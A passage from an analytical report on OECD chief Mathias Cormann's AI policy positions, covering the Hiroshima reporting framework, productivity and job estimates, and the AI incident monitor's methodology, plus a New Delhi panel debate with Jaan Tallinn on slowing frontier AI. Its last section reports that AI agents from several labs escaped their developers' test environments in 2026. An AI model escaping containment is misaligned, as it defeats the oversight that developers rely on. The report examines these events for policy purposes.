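His list of risks was almost as broad, covering ethics, disruption to jobs, security threats, privacy, anti-competitive behaviour and the energy that large models consume. He wanted to mitigate and manage them all, ideally in a "globally well-coordinated and coherent way". He left out disinformation, intellectual property and loss of human control, although they had prompted much of the revision seven months earlier. The GPAI (2024) ministers had been more pointed in their New Delhi declaration, singling out advanced AI systems and their potential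 malicious uses.

Cormann then described four areas of work for the partnership, which he said the delegates' discussions would help shape.

He started with national policies, promising a toolkit that would assess in detail how each country was implementing the Principles and suggest improvements, with advice for different regions and levels of readiness. This could fill a gap, because the existing database relies on governments describing their own policies, and the five-year report found that few of them evaluated their AI strategies. The toolkit's value will depend on whether governments let others see unflattering results.

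The OECD next turned to measurement, building an index to compare countries' AI capacity and a database of public cloud computing power, which firms and researchers can rent. Few governments had assessed how much computing power they had or needed, so even rough figures would help them plan. But the database would miss the computers that companies and governments keep for their own use.

On AI safety, Cormann talked mostly about digital security. He said AI can help detect cyberattacks but can also make them worse. He cited a steep rise in press reports of harm and near-harm from generative AI, and proposed a common framework for reporting such events. Shared reporting would help governments learn from past failures, but it would do less to address the loss of control discussed at Bletchley, because waiting for an incident could be too late. Cormann did not mention the new provision on overriding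 AI systems.

The last task was the environment. Unlike Gurría in his London editorial, Cormann gave both sides of the issue and said that large systems could have "significant environmental footprints". He wanted the partnership to work with other international bodies on a technical standard for measuring them. The 2024 revision had made sustainability an explicit aim but included no method for measuring it, so a standard was a sensible next step. It would let governments compare AI systems' use of energy and other resources, but any limits would still have to come from national law.

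## Cormann, 2025 and 2026: faster adoption, incident reporting and frontier AI safety

Two months after the Belgrade summit, the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, a scientific society, held its first conference at OECD headquarters in Paris. OECD's *Artificial intelligence update and media planner* (2025) listed Cormann as a speaker alongside the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton and the economist Joseph Stiglitz. The OECD does not seem to have published his remarks. Many speakers warned that AI was advancing faster than government frameworks for limiting its risks, according to Center for AI Policy's *IASEAI '25* (2025). Cormann made the same point in New Delhi a year later, though for most of 2025 and 2026 his main message was that countries should adopt AI faster.

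### What AI developers tell the OECD

On 7 February 2025, the conference's second day, the OECD launched the Hiroshima reporting framework. It is a voluntary questionnaire in which developers of advanced AI describe how they apply the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct, including how they assess risks, report incidents and share information. Cormann said in the OECD announcement that this would help build trust in AI systems.

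The announcement named 13 companies that had promised to take part, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Seven of the 13 were Japanese. The list did not include Meta or any Chinese or European developer. The first reports were due by 15 April 2025, and companies can update theirs every year. The OECD's report on the first submissions covered 20 organisations, and by February 2026 Cormann counted 25, in nine countries.

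The OECD was generous in saying that the framework "monitors" how companies apply the code. Companies write their own answers, and the framework includes no audit to check those answers against what they do. A developer with poor safety practices can also decline to take part. The reports are still useful because companies answer the same questions and put their claims on record, where regulators, journalists and the companies' own staff can compare them with the companies' conduct.

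In February 2026 Cormann said the OECD was updating the framework to suit small and medium-sized firms, and version 2.0 followed in May. The update should bring in more reports, but it will probably add less to what governments know about the most advanced models, since small firms rarely build them.

### "Pro-innovation, pro-adoption, and pro-safety"

Cormann spoke twice at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi on 20 February 2026. In his keynote, he said that the OECD helps governments develop "pro-innovation, pro-adoption, and pro-safety AI policies", according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Keynote by Mathias Cormann OECD Secretary-General India AI Impact* (2026). His examples suggest what he meant by the three terms, which he did not define.

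Cormann argued that public policy had helped create the technologies behind AI, from internet connectivity to semiconductors, and could do so again. The OECD was tracking public computing power to help countries plan. It was also tracking investment, and had found that AI firms now received 61% of the world's venture capital, or $259 billion. In 2021 he had put AI's share for 2020 at just over a fifth. US firms accounted for 75% of the value of AI deals, but he did not repeat his earlier warning about market concentration.

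Cormann's examples for adoption were mostly guidance and training. The day before, the OECD had published guidance on due diligence for responsible AI. Due diligence here means looking for harm that a company's own or its suppliers' AI might cause, and dealing with it. The OECD and the International Labour Organization had also written a "playbook" of policies for retraining workers.

For safety, he pointed to the OECD's count of AI incidents and its common framework for reporting them.

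The OECD had also just released its AI Index. In Belgrade, Cormann had described the index as a way to compare countries' AI patents, investment, computing power and skills. He now presented it as a measure of how far governments had implemented the OECD Recommendation on AI, which makes it more useful for holding Adherents to their commitment. Later that morning, the Global Partnership on AI was due to welcome Malta and Saudi Arabia, which would bring it to 46 countries.

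Cormann's formula relies on Gurría's 2019 argument that if safety makes people trust AI, they will use it more, and governments can have all three at once. But a company that spends three months testing a model may lose customers to a competitor that does not, and the formula gives no guidance on which aim should come first.

On AI, Cormann has talked most about adoption. In his June 2026 speech to ministers, he described an intensifying "global race for leadership in AI, semiconductors, and quantum" and named technology leadership among the things no country could achieve alone. He listed AI governance as a priority for his second term but did not discuss AI safety. In *G7 France*, writing for that year's G7 summit at Évian, he asked for reforms to speed up the adoption of technology. On 21 September he published an article headlined *Europe cannot afford to miss AI transformation, with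 fiscal dividend within reach* (Euronews, 2026).

### One percentage point a year

The economic case for this urgency depends heavily on Cormann's statement in the keynote that, with strong adoption, AI could raise labour productivity by up to one percentage point a year across OECD and G20 countries over the next decade. Labour productivity is output per hour worked, and an extra point a year for ten years would leave it about 10% higher than otherwise.

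He was probably drawing on *AI meets trade* (2026), an OECD working paper that came out the following month and covers the same countries and the same ten years. It uses a model in which prices, wages and trade adjust together across many countries and industries. The results depend on how quickly firms adopt AI and how capable AI becomes, so the paper works through several scenarios for each. Productivity gains vary widely between countries even in the central scenario, so Cormann's "up to" one point describes the gain in favourable conditions, and a typical country should expect less.

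An earlier OECD paper, *Miracle or Myth?*, put the gain at 0.4 to 0.9 points a year. It combined evidence on how much AI improves performance at particular tasks with estimates of how much work AI can help with and how many firms will adopt it. The gain is roughly the product of the three, so if half as many firms adopt AI, it falls by about half.

Other institutions have published lower figures for Europe. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *ECB’s Boris Vujčić says fast AI adoption could lift euro area productivity* that Vujčić, the European Central Bank's vice-president, expects 0.3 to 0.4 points a year in the euro area if adoption is fast. *The Impact of AI and Future-Proofing the Economy* (2026), a paper for EU finance ministers, cites International Monetary Fund (IMF) research estimating an average gain for Europe of about 1% in total over five years.

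| Estimate | Area | Extra productivity growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| Cormann, February 2026 | OECD and G20 countries | up to 1 point |
| *Miracle or Myth?* | general estimate | 0.4 to 0.9 points |
| Vujčić, reported by Stanciuc | euro area | 0.3 to 0.4 points |
| IMF, cited in *The Impact of AI and Future-Proofing the Economy* | Europe | about 0.2 points |

The table is only a rough guide because the estimates use different methods and time periods. Cormann's number is at the top of the range, and it requires much wider use of AI than there is now. *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* (Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé, 2026) cites OECD figures showing that the share of firms in OECD countries using AI rose from 8.7% in 2023 to 20.2% in 2025. That is fast growth, but about four in five firms were still not using AI.

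All these figures could also turn out too low, because most early experiments on AI at work tested chatbots and coding assistants, not agents that carry out long tasks by themselves.

### Jobs and the "fiscal dividend"

Cormann also told the summit that, with AI taken into account, about 27% of employment was in the occupations at highest risk of automation. The OECD had published the same figure in July 2023, so it is unlikely to reflect later advances in AI.

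It also doesn't show that the risk has doubled since Gurría's 14%, because the older study assessed individual jobs and the newer one assessed whole occupations. The older method could have rated an accounts clerk as low-risk because she spends most of her day negotiating with suppliers, while the newer one would count her as high-risk if it rated her occupation that way. To find out whether the risk has risen, the OECD would have to apply one method to both periods.

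According to Cormann, 23% of adults with low literacy skills take part in relevant AI training, compared with 61% of those with higher skills. Gurría reported a similar gap in 2019 for training in general, and both wanted governments to close it.

By September Cormann was trying to calm fears about jobs. He wrote in his Euronews article that OECD research had so far found no evidence of AI reducing total employment, according to RIA Novosti's *Генсек ОЭСР рассказал об эффектах от внедрения ИИ* (2026). He added that vacancies had risen in the sectors that use AI most and that new technology explained only a limited part of young people's trouble finding work.

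This is reassuring about the recent past, but it's weak evidence about the much wider adoption that Cormann wants. If only a fifth of firms used AI in 2025, the effects of that wider adoption will mostly not have shown up yet. A stable total can also hide losses for particular groups, as it did in the 2010s, when employment grew three times as fast in the safer occupations as in the riskier ones. Young people may be such a group. André and Schief's study of OECD survey data, *A potential boost from AI in ageing societies*, found that younger workers are more exposed to automation by AI, and that the economic gains depend on workers changing jobs and learning new skills.

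The "fiscal dividend" in the headline is the improvement in public finances that faster growth could bring. Governments would collect more tax, and existing debt would shrink relative to the economy. The size of the dividend depends largely on which productivity estimate is right. If a country's debt equals 100% of its yearly output and stays unchanged, the ratio would fall to about 91% with output 10% higher. It would fall only to about 97% with output 3% higher, as ten years of Vujčić's lower figure would imply.

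The OECD had shared early estimates of AI's effect on public finances with Reuters in February. Reuters' headline, *AI boom will be no free pass for debt-laden major economies*, was less optimistic than the one on Cormann's article. Debt already exceeds yearly output in most rich economies, and ageing populations, interest payments and defence spending will push it up further.

AI could add to some of these costs. *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US*, a Brookings working paper, lists five ways the benefit could shrink. People may live longer and draw pensions for more years, displaced workers may need income support, interest rates may rise, and an AI arms race may increase defence spending. Income may also shift from wages to profits, which would lower average tax rates. This shift could be especially serious in European countries that rely heavily on taxing work.

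### Counting incidents from the news

Cormann's evidence on risk comes mainly from the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. The OECD defines an AI incident as an event in which an AI system led to actual harm, such as injury, damage to property, a violation of rights or disruption of critical infrastructure, and an AI hazard as an event that could plausibly have led to such harm. In one incident the OECD has described, a woman lost €830,000 to scammers.

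OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains how the count works:

1. A commercial service, Event Registry, processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. The OECD takes the events tagged with AI-related terms, about 1,000 a day.
2. A small language model filters out events that look irrelevant. A larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.
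3. The models then classify the individual articles about each event. If most of these disagree with the first label, the event takes the label that is most common among its articles.
4. Another model writes a summary of each remaining event and checks whether the monitor already has it.

The OECD does not independently verify the articles. The monitor adds new articles to an event for only four days, so later coverage may count as a separate event. The methodology page gives the daily total of incidents and hazards as around 10 in one place and 30 in another. Cormann's figure for 2025 fits the lower number.

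In New Delhi, Cormann said that reported incidents and hazards had risen from an average of 92 a month in 2022 to 324 in 2025. This 3.5-fold rise is good evidence that the media now report many more AI problems, but it doesn't measure how much more dangerous AI has become. The total includes events that were only potentially harmful, and both the use of AI and journalists' interest in it grew over the same years. The OECD also changed its method in November 2024 and has been reclassifying older events under the new one, so the comparison depends on how consistently it has reclassified them.

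The 53-fold rise that Cormann cited in Belgrade, in the OECD's *Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Summit* (2024), is much weaker evidence. It covers only generative AI and starts in late 2022, when ChatGPT had only just appeared and newspapers had very little to report. Almost any count that starts so low will rise many times over, and the OECD itself had called the rapid growth "no surprise". Cormann did not give the starting number, so the increase could have been from two cases to about a hundred or from twenty to about a thousand.

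The monitor is better at showing which problems are getting more attention. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, an OECD working paper, sorts the reports into 14 themes, including child safety, cyberattacks and privacy, and tracks each theme's share of the coverage. Using shares removes much of the effect of rising interest in AI overall. But the coverage still omits problems that companies don't disclose, which may be the most important ones for the safety of advanced AI.

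### Cormann and Tallinn on slowing down

Cormann's other appearance in New Delhi was on a panel about frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models. The moderator, Eileen Donahoe, asked him which piece of shared safety infrastructure governments should build first. He answered "coordinated transparency and incident reporting", according to Digital Watch's transcript. He said governments and companies should share information about failures and near misses, so that everyone can learn from a mistake before it spreads. Over time, this could grow into an international incident response centre that passes alerts between governments and AI labs. Companies would not face legal or commercial penalties for reporting in good faith.

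The protection is sensible because a company that expects a lawsuit will be slow to admit a near miss. But Cormann did not say what would happen to companies that reported nothing.

He also went further than in his prepared speeches. He said that because AI moves faster than policy, "occasionally we should slow down", or even pause, to test and audit systems and share the test results. He conceded that this was "not always popular with everyone". His reason was again trust, without which he thought even powerful AI tools would be hard to get widely adopted.

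Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, used aviation to explain why testing takes time. An Airbus A380 leaves so much turbulence behind it that the next plane must keep a safe distance, and air traffic managers need research and simulations to decide what that distance should be. If each country then sets a different one, airlines have a problem. This resembles Cormann's case for interoperability, but Teo added that governments could not go on producing only frameworks and guidelines, and needed better testing tools. Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, said that standards and laws were only "strong on paper" without an agency to enforce them.

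Jaan Tallinn disagreed about the main danger. He was a founding engineer at Skype, an early investor in DeepMind and Anthropic, and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. He was much less worried about how people use AI than about what happens inside the leading companies, which he said were in a "cutthroat race" to build superintelligence, AI that is smarter than the people making it. He said the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both called for a slowdown at Davos the month before, but that no company could slow down alone. The United States was reluctant to step in because its economy and competitive position relied on AI.

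The institute wants governments to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and the public strongly supports building it. Asked how a ban could work, Tallinn said that projects this large need too much money for anyone to carry one out illegally, so the trillions flowing into AI make it easier to govern. He thought that the rest of the world, which has more people and more economic power than the leading AI countries, could force them to act if it understood the danger.

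Cormann and Tallinn both talked about slowing down. Cormann wanted occasional pauses to check AI systems before people rely on them, but did not suggest that governments should stop anyone from building more capable ones. Tallinn wanted to slow the race to build more capable systems. Cormann saw transparency as a way to help companies and governments fix mistakes, whereas Tallinn hoped that if more people knew what the heads of AI companies know, they would demand a slowdown.

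Cormann's proposal is much easier for governments to accept, and it would help with fraud, cyberattacks and faulty products, where people can learn from one failure how to prevent the next. Like the reporting framework he proposed in Belgrade, it does less about loss of human control. Tallinn's proposal addresses that danger directly, but it needs the cooperation of the governments with the most to lose from it, and he suggested no way to get that cooperation other than public pressure. When Donahoe asked what to do in the next year or two, Cormann said that no single measure would make everyone safe and that there was "catch up to be played". Tallinn repeated that the world needed to slow down.

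### The agents that escaped their tests

Later in 2026, AI agents from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI got out of their developers' test environments. Cormann does not seem to have commented publicly on these cases by early December. Régis and colleagues discussed them on the OECD's AI blog on 4 December, with a disclaimer that their views were not necessarily the OECD's. They pointed out that assessing a risk usually means estimating how likely it is and how bad it would be, but that nobody can estimate either with much confidence for new AI systems, so governments that wait for conclusive data may act too late. They recommended making society less vulnerable and limiting how far harm can spread, while keeping the ability to change course.

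The escapes strengthen Cormann's case for sharing near misses. A prompt warning from the first company affected could have led the others to check their own test environments, and a monitor that relies on news reports cannot warn them until the story is public. But the escapes also support Tallinn's point that serious failures can happen inside the labs, before a model reaches any customer. Due diligence by the firms that adopt AI would not have prevented the escapes. An incident response centre might help if companies had to report to it, but Cormann has so far described reporting only as something they would do in good faith.
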